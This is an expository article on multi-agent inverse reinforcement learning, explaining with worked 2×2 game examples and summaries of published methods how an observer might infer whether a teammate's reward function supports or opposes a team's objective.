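# Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning of a teammate's reward function

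## What does it mean to infer a teammate's reward from its behaviour?

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning (MAIRL) is a family of methods that use a record of how a group of agents behaved to estimate what each one is pursuing. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from the behaviour.

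*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and derived three algorithms for it. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to four simulated traffic signals, run by a central controller that maximised a weighted sum of their rewards. The task was to recover those rewards by watching the signals change. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) credits this work as the first multi-agent extension of IRL and notes that it did not address competition. The controller steered every signal towards a common goal, so there was no need to infer whether the signals were cooperating.

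That question does arise in teams without such a controller. Suppose everyone knows the team's goal, but nobody has checked what one member is pursuing. Can an observer tell from records of play whether this teammate pursues the team's goal or something opposed to it? Counting harmful moves is not enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) warn in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that the same behaviour can stem from a desire to help, to harm or to manipulate. The observer also usually cares about situations that the record does not contain yet. A correctly recovered reward function would cover those too, because it implies what the teammate would do with a new partner or under new rules.

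### The game and the record

The standard model of several agents acting over time is the *Markov game*, or stochastic game. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) describes it as a combination of a Markov decision process, which has one player and many states, and a matrix game, which has many players and one state. A Markov game therefore has many players and many states. At each step, every agent picks an action. These actions together form the joint action, and transition probabilities P determine how likely each next state is. Each agent i then receives its own reward R_i, which may depend on every agent's action, not only its own.

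An agent's *policy* gives the probability that it chooses each available action in each state. Its *return* is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Each agent tries to maximize its expected return.

The observer's evidence consists of *joint trajectories*, which record, in order, the states the game visited and the actions all the agents took. The observer also knows the *team objective* T, the reward function the team is supposed to maximise, but doesn't know the reward function of one agent, the teammate. The other team members are the teammate's partners.

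The smallest case worth studying has one partner, one teammate and a single round. The partner picks a1 or a2, the teammate picks b1 or b2, and the team earns:

| | Teammate plays b1 | Teammate plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner plays a1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Partner plays a2** | 1 | 0 |

The team gets two more points if the partner chooses a1 over a2, whatever the teammate does, and one more point if the teammate chooses b1 over b2, whatever the partner does. So a teammate whose reward is T plays b1, while one whose reward is −T plays b2, and the team gets one point less.

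The reward −T is the most direct example of a *hostile reward*, meaning one whose pursuit leads the teammate to lower the team's return when it could do otherwise. Because this definition depends on effects, a reward can be hostile without referring to the team. For example, a robot that plays b2 because b2 drains less battery also lowers the team's return, though it gains nothing from the loss itself.

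One round would be enough to identify the teammate's reward if T and −T were the only candidates and the teammate never made mistakes, but neither condition holds in practice. A b2 in the record might come from −T, from the battery or from a mistake. A b1 might come from a reward that agrees with T this time but would differ from it in other circumstances.

### From behaviour to constraints

How does behaviour say anything about reward in the first place? Only with the help of an assumption, namely that the agent chooses well by its own lights. A single agent in a hallway is enough to show the step. Two doors lead to two rooms, left and right, and the agent stays for good in whichever room it enters. Let r_L be the reward per step in the left room and r_R the reward per step in the right one. The observer sees the agent go left. If the agent maximises its return, going left must be worth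 at least as much as going right:

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_L}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\, r_R}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r_L \ge r_R .$$

One observed choice plus one assumption of rationality gives one inequality on the unknown reward.

The general version repeats this for every state and every action the agent could have taken instead. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes through Ng and Russell's argument for rewards that depend only on the state. The reward in the current state is then the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels, and what remains is a comparison of expected future values: the states that the chosen action leads to must be worth at least as much, on average, as the states that any other action leads to. Those values are themselves linear in the reward once the observer knows the agent's policy. The whole set of conditions therefore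 becomes a list of linear inequalities,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a,$$

where R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the agent's own policy, P_a holds those for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. A computer can search such a system with standard linear programming.

Many different rewards satisfy these inequalities. In the hallway, rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy r_L ≥ r_R, but so do 100 and 99, −5 and −6, and 0 and 0. Natarajan and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by a heuristic, which is to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. That is a reasonable way to get an answer, but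 the analyst is adding a preference that can't be inferred from the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), repeating an observation that Russell made in 1998, stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. It only narrows the possibilities to a set of rewards, called the *feasible reward set*.

Some members of that collection look nothing like each other. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy alone. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is an obvious one. A less obvious one is *potential-based shaping*: choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

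$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel in pairs. The agent gains a discounted amount from Φ when it arrives in a state and loses the same amount on the next step, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. This shifts the return of every course of action from that start by the same amount, so the ranking of actions does not change.

A numerical example shows how misleading a shaped reward can look. Suppose the left room gives a reward of 1 per step, the right room and the hallway give 0, and γ = 0.9. The return is then 9 for going left and 0 for going right. Now set Φ to −20 for the left room and 0 elsewhere. The step through the left door now has a reward of −18, and each later step in the room gives 3 instead of 1. The return from going left is −18 + 27, which is still 9. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the new reward table shows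 a heavy penalty on the very step it takes. An observer looking for hostility therefore can't conclude from a negative reward on a helpful move that the teammate is averse to helping.

Lu and colleagues proved that the same holds in Markov games, where each agent i may have its own function Φ_i. Shaping of this form preserves every Nash equilibrium (the several-agent counterpart of an optimal policy). They also proved a converse, that for any other added term of this kind there may be a game in which the equilibrium changes.

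### Why other agents make it harder

In the hallway, the agent's best choice depended only on its reward, but in a team it also depends on the agent's partners. If the teammate in the 2×2 game has a reward of 1 when the two players' numbers match, at (a1,b1) and (a2,b2), and 0 otherwise, its best move is b1 against a1 and b2 against a2. An observer who ignored the partner would see the teammate switch between b1 and b2 for no apparent reason.

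One remedy is to hold the partners' policies fixed. From the teammate's side the partners then become part of the scenery, a source of chance like the weather, and the game reduces to an ordinary single-agent problem. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, refer to this as the induced Markov decision process. Write π_{−i} for the policies of everyone except agent i. The induced problem averages both the transitions and the reward over what the others do:

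$$P^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$R^{\pi_{-i}}(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

If the partner in the 2×2 game plays a1 with probability p, a teammate with reward T expects 1 + 2p from b1 and 2p from b2, so b1 is better by one point whatever p is. The teammate that likes matching expects p from b1 and 1 − p from b2, so b1 is better only when p is above one half.

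With the partners held fixed, the single-agent argument applies unchanged and yields inequalities on the teammate's reward, averaged under that one partner policy. For example, against a partner that always plays a1, the reward T and the matching reward both lead to b1. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) states more generally that a reward that explains an agent's behaviour perfectly in one interaction may fail to predict how the agent responds once the other side changes its strategy. The observer also has to estimate the partner's policy from the same record, which adds some error.

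The partners are usually choosing too, of course, and reacting to the teammate while it reacts to them. "Optimal" then no longer has a meaning for one agent alone. Game theory replaces it with equilibrium, most often *Nash equilibrium*: a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. In symbols, with V_i for agent i's expected return,

$$V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*) \quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i .$$

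In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal in the single-agent problem that the others' policies create. When both players of the 2×2 game have reward T, the only Nash equilibrium is (a1,b1) and the team earns 3. When the partner has T and the teammate has −T, the only equilibrium is (a1,b2) and the team earns 2, so play can be stable even when the teammate is working against the team.

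A game may also have several equilibria. If both players liked matching, (a1,b1) and (a2,b2) would each be one. Freihaut and Ramponi regard this as the first fundamental difference between the single-agent and the multi-agent problem. All optimal policies of a lone agent achieve the same return, whereas two equilibria of one game can give the players very different returns. Even an observer who knows every reward cannot always predict the players' behaviour, and this uncertainty also affects attempts to infer rewards from behaviour.

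Nash equilibrium has a further drawback for anyone working from real records: it leaves no room for error. Under T, the teammate's probability of playing b2 is zero, so a single b2 rules T out altogether. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a softer notion, the *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE). In its most common form each agent chooses by a softmax rule,

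$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,\bar Q_i(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\!\big(\beta\,\bar Q_i(s,a')\big)},$$

where Q̄_i(s,a) is the return agent i can expect after taking action a in state s, averaged over what the others do. In versions for Markov games that expectation often includes a bonus for randomness in the agent's own later choices. The number β is the *inverse temperature*, which sets how sharply the agent favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random; as β grows it comes close to always choosing the best. Everyone's probabilities feed into everyone else's averages, so an equilibrium is a set of policies that reproduces itself when all the agents apply the rule at once. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a point exists in the one-shot games they studied, and that under the softmax rule these equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the errors shrink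 to zero.

In the 2×2 game, b1 is worth one point more than b2 to a teammate with reward T, so the teammate plays b1 about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. A teammate with reward −T plays b2 at the same rates. At β = 1, observing b2 once therefore favours −T over T by a factor of only about 2.7, and a teammate with reward T will still play b2 in roughly a quarter of rounds.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) presents a method, inspired by quantal response, that scales to large games. "Adversarial" here describes the training. One neural network, the policy, produces behaviour, while another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish it from the recorded behaviour, and each improves against the other. The researchers take the reward estimate from a component of the discriminator. The recorded agents may be entirely friendly.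 Villin and Dimitrakakis use "adversarial" to describe the agents themselves. Each agent in their model has an altruism level, which is the weight it puts on the others' rewards, and an agent with a negative level is adversarial because it gains from their loss. "Hostile" is the safer word for such an agent, since researchers can use adversarial training on a harmless team or search for a hostile teammate without a discriminator.

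## How do equilibrium assumptions turn joint behaviour into reward estimates?

Suppose the partner plays a1 and the teammate plays b1 in the 2×2 game. An observer who takes this pair to be a Nash equilibrium concludes that neither player could have gained by switching alone. Writing r₁ for the partner's reward and r₂ for the teammate's, that gives one inequality for each player:

$$r_1(a1,b1)\ge r_1(a2,b1),\qquad r_2(a1,b1)\ge r_2(a1,b2).$$

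The teammate's inequality compares two of the four entries in its reward table, both from the row in which the partner plays a1. The team objective T satisfies it, since 3 ≥ 2, but −T does not, since −3 < −2, so the observer can rule out the simplest form of opposition. However, the observer never saw the teammate respond to a2, so the a2 row could hold any values. For example, the inequality also allows r₂ = (1, 0; 3, 2), with the a1 row listed first, which is T with its rows swapped. A teammate with this reward also plays b1, but it would prefer the partner to choose a2, which lowers the team's reward by two points.

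### The same inequalities over many states

When a game has many states, switching actions also changes where play goes next, so the comparison has to include future rewards. Let V_i^π(s) be agent i's expected return from state s when everyone follows the observed policies π. The value of a joint action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q_i^\pi(s,a_1,a_2)=R_i(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,V_i^\pi(s').$$

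At a Nash equilibrium, no other action would give agent i a higher Q value in any state, averaged over the other player's choices. These conditions are linear in the reward, as in the single-agent case. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, write them for two players as

$$(B_\pi-B_{\pi\mid a_i})\,D_\pi\,r_i\ge 0\quad\text{for every action }a_i,\qquad D_\pi=I+\gamma P(I-\gamma G_\pi)^{-1}B_\pi .$$

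The vector r_i lists agent i's reward for each state and joint action. B_π averages a vector of this form over the joint actions that the observed policies produce, and B_{π|a_i} does the same with agent i always taking a_i. G_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under π, and D_π converts immediate rewards into the Q values above. The 2×2 game has one state and no future, so D_π drops out and the teammate's condition reduces to r₂(a1,b1) − r₂(a1,b2) ≥ 0, as before.

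Two players with five actions each have 25 joint actions, so each player's reward has 25 unknown entries per state. The equilibrium condition gives at most five inequalities per state to constrain them, and this gap between unknowns and constraints grows with the number of actions and players.

### Picking one reward from the many

Every method therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. One option is to use a linear programme to find rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by as much as possible. Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, considered agents that may either cooperate or be strictly non-cooperative. Their method infers rewards one agent at a time and assumes that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. As Lin and colleagues restate it, the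 method maximises the sum, over all states, of the smallest margin by which the observed policy beats an alternative action, minus a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the reward entries. The penalty favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

For the teammate in the 2×2 game, the programme makes r₂(a1,b1) − r₂(a1,b2) large while keeping everything else small. If the analyst also limits each entry to between −1 and 1 and sets the penalty low enough, the result is (1, −1; 0, 0). Over the four outcomes, this reward has a correlation of about 0.32 with T. The correlation is poor evidence of mild friendliness, because the penalty set half of the table to zero and a teammate with the row-swapped reward would have led to exactly the same output.

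A Bayesian observer starts from a prior, a statement of which rewards seemed plausible before seeing any play. With a Gaussian prior, the most probable reward that fits the behaviour solves a quadratic programme:

$$\min_r\ \tfrac12\,(r-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)\quad\text{subject to the equilibrium inequalities.}$$

Here μ is the reward the observer expected, and Σ describes how uncertain the observer was about each entry and which entries they expected to vary together. The solution is the reward nearest to μ that satisfies the inequalities.

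This can go badly wrong for an observer who suspects the teammate. Let μ be −T, that is (−3, −2; −1, 0), and let the entries be independent and equally uncertain. After the observer sees (a1,b1), only the first two entries conflict with the teammate's Nash inequality, and the smallest correction moves both to −2.5. The recovered reward, (−2.5, −2.5; −1, 0), has a correlation of −0.95 with T, so the observer still considers the teammate almost perfectly opposed to the team after seeing it make the helpful move. This reward barely explains the choice, because it leaves the teammate indifferent between b1 and b2. But requiring b1 to be better by a full point gives (−2, −3; −1, 0), and the correlation is still −0.8. An observer who began with μ = T would get T back unchanged.

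Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, predicted behaviour first and derived a reward afterwards. They studied one-round games and *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and no player gains by disobeying. In their model, each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, and all players share the same unknown weight vector w. A player's *regret* is what it could have gained by changing its action. Since the observer doesn't know w, they required the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible w. They proved this requirement is equivalent to a set of linear constraints on the prediction. Infinitely many predictions usually satisfy those constraints, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread-out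 distribution over outcomes.

The solution assigns each joint action a the probability

$$\hat\sigma(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\sum_f \rho_f(a)\cdot v_f\Big),$$

where f runs over the ways a player could change its action, ρ_f(a) lists how much each feature would change as a result, and v_f is a vector of weights that the optimisation finds. Outcomes with high regret become improbable. A weighted average of the vectors v_f then serves as the estimate of w.

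Waugh and colleagues tested this on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, giving over 16,000 possible outcomes. The drivers cared mainly about travel time and slightly about fuel. The method came close to its best predictive accuracy after only 16 observed outcomes, while counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to become more accurate than the method. The method also predicted behaviour in four altered games. After a new highway was added, for example, its prediction error was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model, about 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true distribution.

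These are good prediction results, but none includes a comparison of the estimated weights with the true ones. The shared vector w also matters when looking for a hostile teammate, because in the routing game it means that every driver weighs time against fuel in the same way, each for its own trip. The model could represent a driver who wanted to delay the others only if the analyst had included other drivers' delays among the features and allowed that driver to weight them differently.

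*Computational Rationalization* (2013), a later version of the work, notes that a game can have infinitely many correlated equilibria with very different properties. It also shows that a variant of the method for players who act independently can recover a Nash equilibrium from demonstrations if the game is constant-sum, meaning that the players' rewards always add up to the same number. In such a game one player's gain is the other's loss, so the analyst knows that the players' interests are opposed before estimating any rewards.

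### Friend or foe by assumption

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) assumed that the two players' rewards are exact opposites (r₁ = −r₂) and that both use *minimax* play, in which each player secures the best result it can against an opponent who does the same. A companion paper, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), adds the assumption that each player knows the other's rewards perfectly.

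In the 2×2 game, the partner chose a1 over a2, so r₁(a1,b1) ≥ r₁(a2,b1). If the observer assumes r₁ = −r₂, it follows that r₂(a1,b1) ≤ r₂(a2,b1), so a1 is no better than a2 for the teammate. If the observer instead assumes a common reward, r₁ = r₂, the same choice implies that a1 is at least as good as a2 for the teammate. Both agents behave the same way in the two cases, so the difference in the teammate's inferred preference comes entirely from how the observer linked the two rewards.

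Lin and colleagues tested the method on a soccer game with a 4×5 board and 800 states. Players could move, stand still or, when they had the ball, shoot at goal, and a player could lose the ball to the other in a collision. The observer knew both players' complete policies and tried to infer where the goals were and how likely each player was to score from each square. They ran the method with six priors. The average error in the estimated scoring probabilities was 0.45 with the weakest prior and 0.026 with the strongest.

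Correlations in the prior mattered more than the expected reward values. With the weak guess about values, the error fell to 0.067 when the prior included two structural facts: a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands, and all other moves earn the same reward in a given state. A strong guess about values without that structure gave an error of 0.21.

The researchers then had a new player use each recovered reward against one of the original players, for 10,000 rounds per setting. With the weakest prior, the new player won none of the decided games, which was worse than moving at random (about 23% when a collision transferred the ball 40% of the time). With the weak guess and the strong structure, it won 49.6%, about the same as with the true reward. The observed play was identical in all six cases. Lin and colleagues also found that estimates of shooting ability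 got worse when players seldom lost the ball in collisions, because they then dribbled and rarely shot. As in the a2 row of the 2×2 game, behaviour only weakly constrains the value of situations that players avoid.

The 2018 paper by Lin and colleagues covers five solution concepts for two-player games, ranging from full cooperation to outright conflict. Two of them bear most directly on hostility, and in both, no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a *coordination equilibrium*, each player also gets the highest reward it could get from any joint action. In an *adversarial equilibrium*, no player would be hurt if the other changed strategy. The term is unrelated to adversarial training.

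Suppose the players always play (a1,b1). Under a coordination equilibrium, r₂(a1,b1) must be the largest of the teammate's four entries. T passes because its largest entry, 3, is at (a1,b1). The row-swapped reward (1, 0; 3, 2) fails because the teammate would get 3 at (a2,b1) but gets only 1 at (a1,b1). Under an adversarial equilibrium, the teammate must still prefer b1 to b2 against a1, but must not get less if the partner switches to a2. The row-swapped reward meets both conditions, since 1 ≥ 0 and 1 ≤ 3. T fails the second because the teammate's reward would drop from 3 to 1. The correlation between the row-swapped reward and T is −0.6, so the same observation is compatible with a teammate who shares the team's objective or one whose reward opposes it, depending on which equilibrium the observer assumes.

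The other three concepts are *utilitarian*, meaning here that they involve the players' total reward. The table lists what each concept permits, with "yes" meaning that some reward for the partner makes the combination fit.

| What the observer assumes about (a1,b1) | T | (1, 0; 3, 2) | −T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy: highest total reward of all joint actions | yes | yes | yes |
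| Coordination equilibrium | yes | no | no |
| Adversarial equilibrium | no | yes | no |
| Utilitarian Nash or correlated equilibrium: highest total reward among equilibria of that kind | yes | yes | no |

The most cooperative assumption, in the first row, is the only one that permits −T, because it constrains only the sum of the two rewards. If the partner's reward is 2T and the teammate's is −T, the sum is T, and (a1,b1) is the best joint action. The teammate would personally do better with b2, but Lin and colleagues allow players under this concept to sacrifice their own benefit for a better overall outcome. A central controller that maximises a sum of rewards raises the same difficulty. In the traffic experiment by Natarajan and colleagues, a controller using the learned rewards matched the expert and even significantly outperformed it. Only the total matters for directing traffic, so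 this result is not evidence that the method divided the total correctly among the signals.

The contrast between coordination and adversarial equilibrium needs qualifying for a teammate with the row-swapped reward. Its reward is negatively correlated with T, but the teammate plays b1 whatever the partner does, which is also what the team wants. It therefore never lowers the team's return in this one-round game, so it isn't hostile in the sense used here. It would become hostile if it could persuade the partner to play a2.

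The second qualification is that an observer who knows the partner's reward is T can reject the adversarial reading. With that reward, (a1,b1) can't be an adversarial equilibrium, because the teammate's switch to b2 would hurt the partner. The adversarial reading requires a different partner reward, such as (−1, 0; −3, −2), the negative of the teammate's. Lin and colleagues treat both rewards as unknown, so their programme can assign the partner whatever reward satisfies the adversarial assumption. Even when the observer knows the partner's reward, both T and its row-swapped version remain possible rewards for the teammate under plain Nash equilibrium.

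Lin and colleagues write that the solution concept "must be known to the game observers", because nobody can infer it from the players' actions. They use the Gaussian prior and quadratic programme for the cooperative strategy and for the coordination and adversarial equilibria. They use a linear programme for the utilitarian Nash and correlated equilibria, which looks for rewards under which the observed play has a high total value and falls little short of the best joint action. This objective favours rewards under which the observed play was good for the two players together.

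Their estimated rewards were very accurate in tests on two small grid games in which two agents try to reach home. In the first game, the normalised error was 0.0015 for the cooperative strategy, 0.026 for the coordination equilibrium, 0.0013 for the utilitarian correlated equilibrium and zero for the utilitarian Nash equilibrium. On the same four problems, errors ranged from 0.085 to 0.104 for Reddy and colleagues' approach and from 0.061 to 0.409 for single-agent IRL.

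The setting was favourable, though. Lin and colleagues generated the behaviour from the same equilibrium that the method assumed. They suggest that this, along with strong prior information and the agents' noise-free movements, may help explain the accuracy of the two utilitarian equilibrium methods. They also removed the policies for some of the 72 states and filled the gaps with random choice. Removing one state's policy raised the error for the utilitarian Nash equilibrium from zero to 0.052, and removing ten raised it to 0.116.

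For the adversarial equilibrium, they used soccer again. With strong priors, a player using the recovered reward did as well as one using the true reward, but with the weakest prior it never won. Even that weakest prior gave each player a positive expected reward when it had the ball and a negative one when its opponent did, so the prior, like the equilibrium, assumed that the players were opponents. That is sensible for soccer, but using such a prior to test whether a teammate is really an opponent would assume the answer.

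None of the grid-game tests covered cases where the observer picks the wrong equilibrium concept, for instance by assuming coordination when one player is hostile. Mixed motives remain a problem. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) describe multi-agent IRL algorithms as having difficulty balancing cooperative and competitive objectives in general-sum games, where the players' rewards need not be identical or sum to zero.

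### One player at a time

Fu and colleagues run single-agent IRL on each player's induced Markov decision process, in which the other players' policies stay fixed. Their method assumes no relation between the players' rewards. It doesn't need to compute an equilibrium of the whole game, which is often the most computationally demanding part, and it doesn't require the game to have only one equilibrium.

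Two proven guarantees rest on a condition called utility matching, which requires a policy that is optimal for the learned reward to earn within ε of what the recorded policy earns, under every reward function in the class the observer considers. If this condition holds, the recorded behaviour is an approximate Nash equilibrium under the learned rewards in any Markov game. In one-round games, behaviour optimised for the learned rewards is also close to an equilibrium under the players' true rewards.

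In a Markov game, errors in the estimated policies of the other players can add up. Fu and colleagues bound the extra mismatch by 2r_max Nc/(1−γ)², where r_max is the largest possible reward, N the number of players, c the worst error in an imitated policy and γ the discount factor. With two players, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and an error of one percentage point, the bound is 4, while the maximum possible discounted return is 10. The actual mismatch may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weak in long games.

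The more serious limitation is that a reward learned this way can't depend on what the other players do. In the 2×2 game, the method might assign the teammate a reward of 1 for b1 and 0 for b2 in both rows. This estimate has a correlation of 0.45 with T, and the observer would arrive at it whether the teammate's true reward was T or T with its rows swapped.

Fu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight while the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. The researchers showed their method the equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. It gave the first driver a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and the second −0.233 for swerving and 0.267 for going straight,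 whatever the other did. These rewards reproduce the behaviour with zero regret, but they describe a cooperative game in which both drivers get exactly what they want. In the original game, the first driver swerved only to avoid the crash and would much rather the second had swerved.

In a second test, one agent tried to reach a landmark while another tried to push it away. The learned behaviour had a maximum regret of 0.067 under the true rewards, compared with 0.011 for the recorded behaviour and 41.3 for random play. The researchers considered this roughly equivalent to the results of two methods that imitate behaviour, one of them adversarially trained. They used regret because they saw no obvious way to measure how close a learned reward was to the true one in such a game. However, a learned reward can produce low regret and still get the players' relationship wrong, as in Chicken.

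To measure what they call understanding of a game, Fu and colleagues proposed *player-agnostic rationality*. With R̂_i for the learned reward and R_i* for the true one, they require

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}\hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R_i^*(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\varepsilon$$

for each agent and for all policies π_{−i} of the other players, including policies that never occurred in the record. This is a much better criterion for judging a teammate than fitting one equilibrium, because it asks about new partners. As stated, however, it compares only how much the agent could earn. A reward of 1 for b1 and 0 for b2 and a reward of 0 for b1 and 1 for b2 both allow a best return of 1 against any partner. By this definition one is a perfect estimate of the other, even though they lead to opposite moves. An observer worried about hostility would need to check that the chosen actions agree as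 well.

The auction experiment comes closer to such a check, because it measures what a bidder earns when it acts on a learned reward. Four simulated bidders took part in a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. The researchers learned the first bidder's reward, then lowered the average valuations of the other three and let the first bidder adapt. A bidder using a reward represented by a neural network earned 0.223 in the original auction and 0.366 in the changed one. The second figure is slightly below the 0.386 earned by repeating the old bidding strategy, and a bidder with the true reward earned 0.464. A bidder using a learned reward with a single unknown number, the average value it put on the item, earned 0.458.

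The restricted version generalised because the researchers had supplied the rest of the reward. They assumed that a winning bidder gets its valuation minus the price and a losing bidder gets nothing. That is a reasonable assumption in an ordinary auction, but if a bidder also enjoyed seeing its rivals overpay, the method could fit its bids only by assigning it the wrong valuation.

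## How does adversarial training recover a separate reward for each agent?

Linear and quadratic programmes work on a table of states and usually need the probabilities of moving between them. Such a table isn't available when several agents move continuously around a plane and push one another. Adversarial methods replace the table with neural networks and the probabilities with a simulator, so the observer must be able to run the game but doesn't have to write its rules as equations. These methods repeatedly simulate the game with trial policies, compare the results with the recorded play, and adjust both the policies and the reward estimates until the simulated play resembles the recorded play.

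### Imitation without a usable reward

Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method known as MA-GAIL for copying the behaviour of a group. Each agent i has a policy network and its own discriminator D_i, which takes a state and the agent's action and estimates the probability that the pair came from the record. The discriminators train to maximise

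$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}\Big[\sum_i\log D_i(s,a_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\Big[\sum_i\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

(Song and colleagues swap the two labels.) The policies then train using the discriminators' scores as rewards, so an agent gets a higher reward for actions that look like the recorded ones.

The analyst can also build in an assumption about how the agents' rewards relate. One version of MA-GAIL gives all agents the same reward, another gives two agents exactly opposite rewards, and a "decentralised" version assumes no relationship. Song and colleagues compared them on a simulated game called keep-away, in which a runner tries to reach a target landmark and a blocker, which doesn't know which landmark is the target, tries to stop it. They matched each copied blocker against a runner trained by plain supervised copying. The runner's average reward was 23.28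 when the analyst had assumed a shared reward, 23.19 under opposite rewards and 23.56 under no assumption. Lower is better for the blocker, so wrongly assuming a shared reward did no visible harm to its copy. The assumption mattered more for copies of the runner, which earned 26.61 under a shared reward and 28.73 under no assumption. A good copy of a hostile agent is therefore weak evidence that the method has correctly identified the agent as hostile.

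A more basic problem with using MA-GAIL as a source of rewards is that the better it imitates the teammate, the less the observer can learn about the reward from its discriminator. The best possible discriminator outputs an action's frequency in the record divided by the sum of its frequencies in the record and in the simulation. Suppose the teammate in the 2×2 game has reward T and inverse temperature β = 1, so that it plays b1 73% of the time. Once the copy does the same, the discriminator outputs 0.73/(0.73 + 0.73) = ½ for b1 and 0.27/(0.27 + 0.27) = ½ for b2. It would also output ½ for both actions if the teammate had reward −T and the copy matched it.

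### An equilibrium that gives probabilities

Yu and colleagues designed their method, MA-AIRL, so that the final discriminator would still contain a reward. They began with maximum entropy IRL, a single-agent approach in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. The observer looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

Doing this for several agents requires a formula for the probability of a joint action, given everyone's rewards. A quantal response equilibrium doesn't supply one directly, because it is defined by conditions that the policies must satisfy together. Yu and colleagues therefore proposed a *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*, or LSBRE, which they define through a process. In a one-round game, the process starts from any joint action. One agent at a time then redraws its action in response to the current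 actions of the others, with probability

$$P(a_i\mid a_{-i})=\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\!\big(\beta\,r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)} .$$

If the agents keep doing this, each joint action occurs with a stable long-run frequency, and those frequencies are the equilibrium. For longer games, the construction works backwards from the last step, adding expected future rewards and a bonus for randomness to r_i.

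Suppose both players of the 2×2 game earn 1 for matching numbers and 0 otherwise, and β = 1. Whoever redraws matches the other player 73% of the time, so the pair matches 73% of the time in the LSBRE. In an ordinary quantal response equilibrium, the players choose independently. The only such equilibrium here has both choosing at random, so they match half the time. LSBRE can thus represent players whose choices are coordinated.

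It has more trouble with players who want opposite things. Suppose the partner earns 1 for matching and the teammate earns 1 for not matching. The pair matches 73% of the time after the partner redraws and only 27% of the time after the teammate does, and no single set of frequencies for the four joint actions fits both rules. If a randomly chosen player redraws at each turn, the pair matches half the time, and an observer who infers preferences from these frequencies will conclude that neither player cares about matching. If the players alternate and the observer looks just after the teammate's turn, the pair matches 27% of the time, and the partner appears to dislike matching too.

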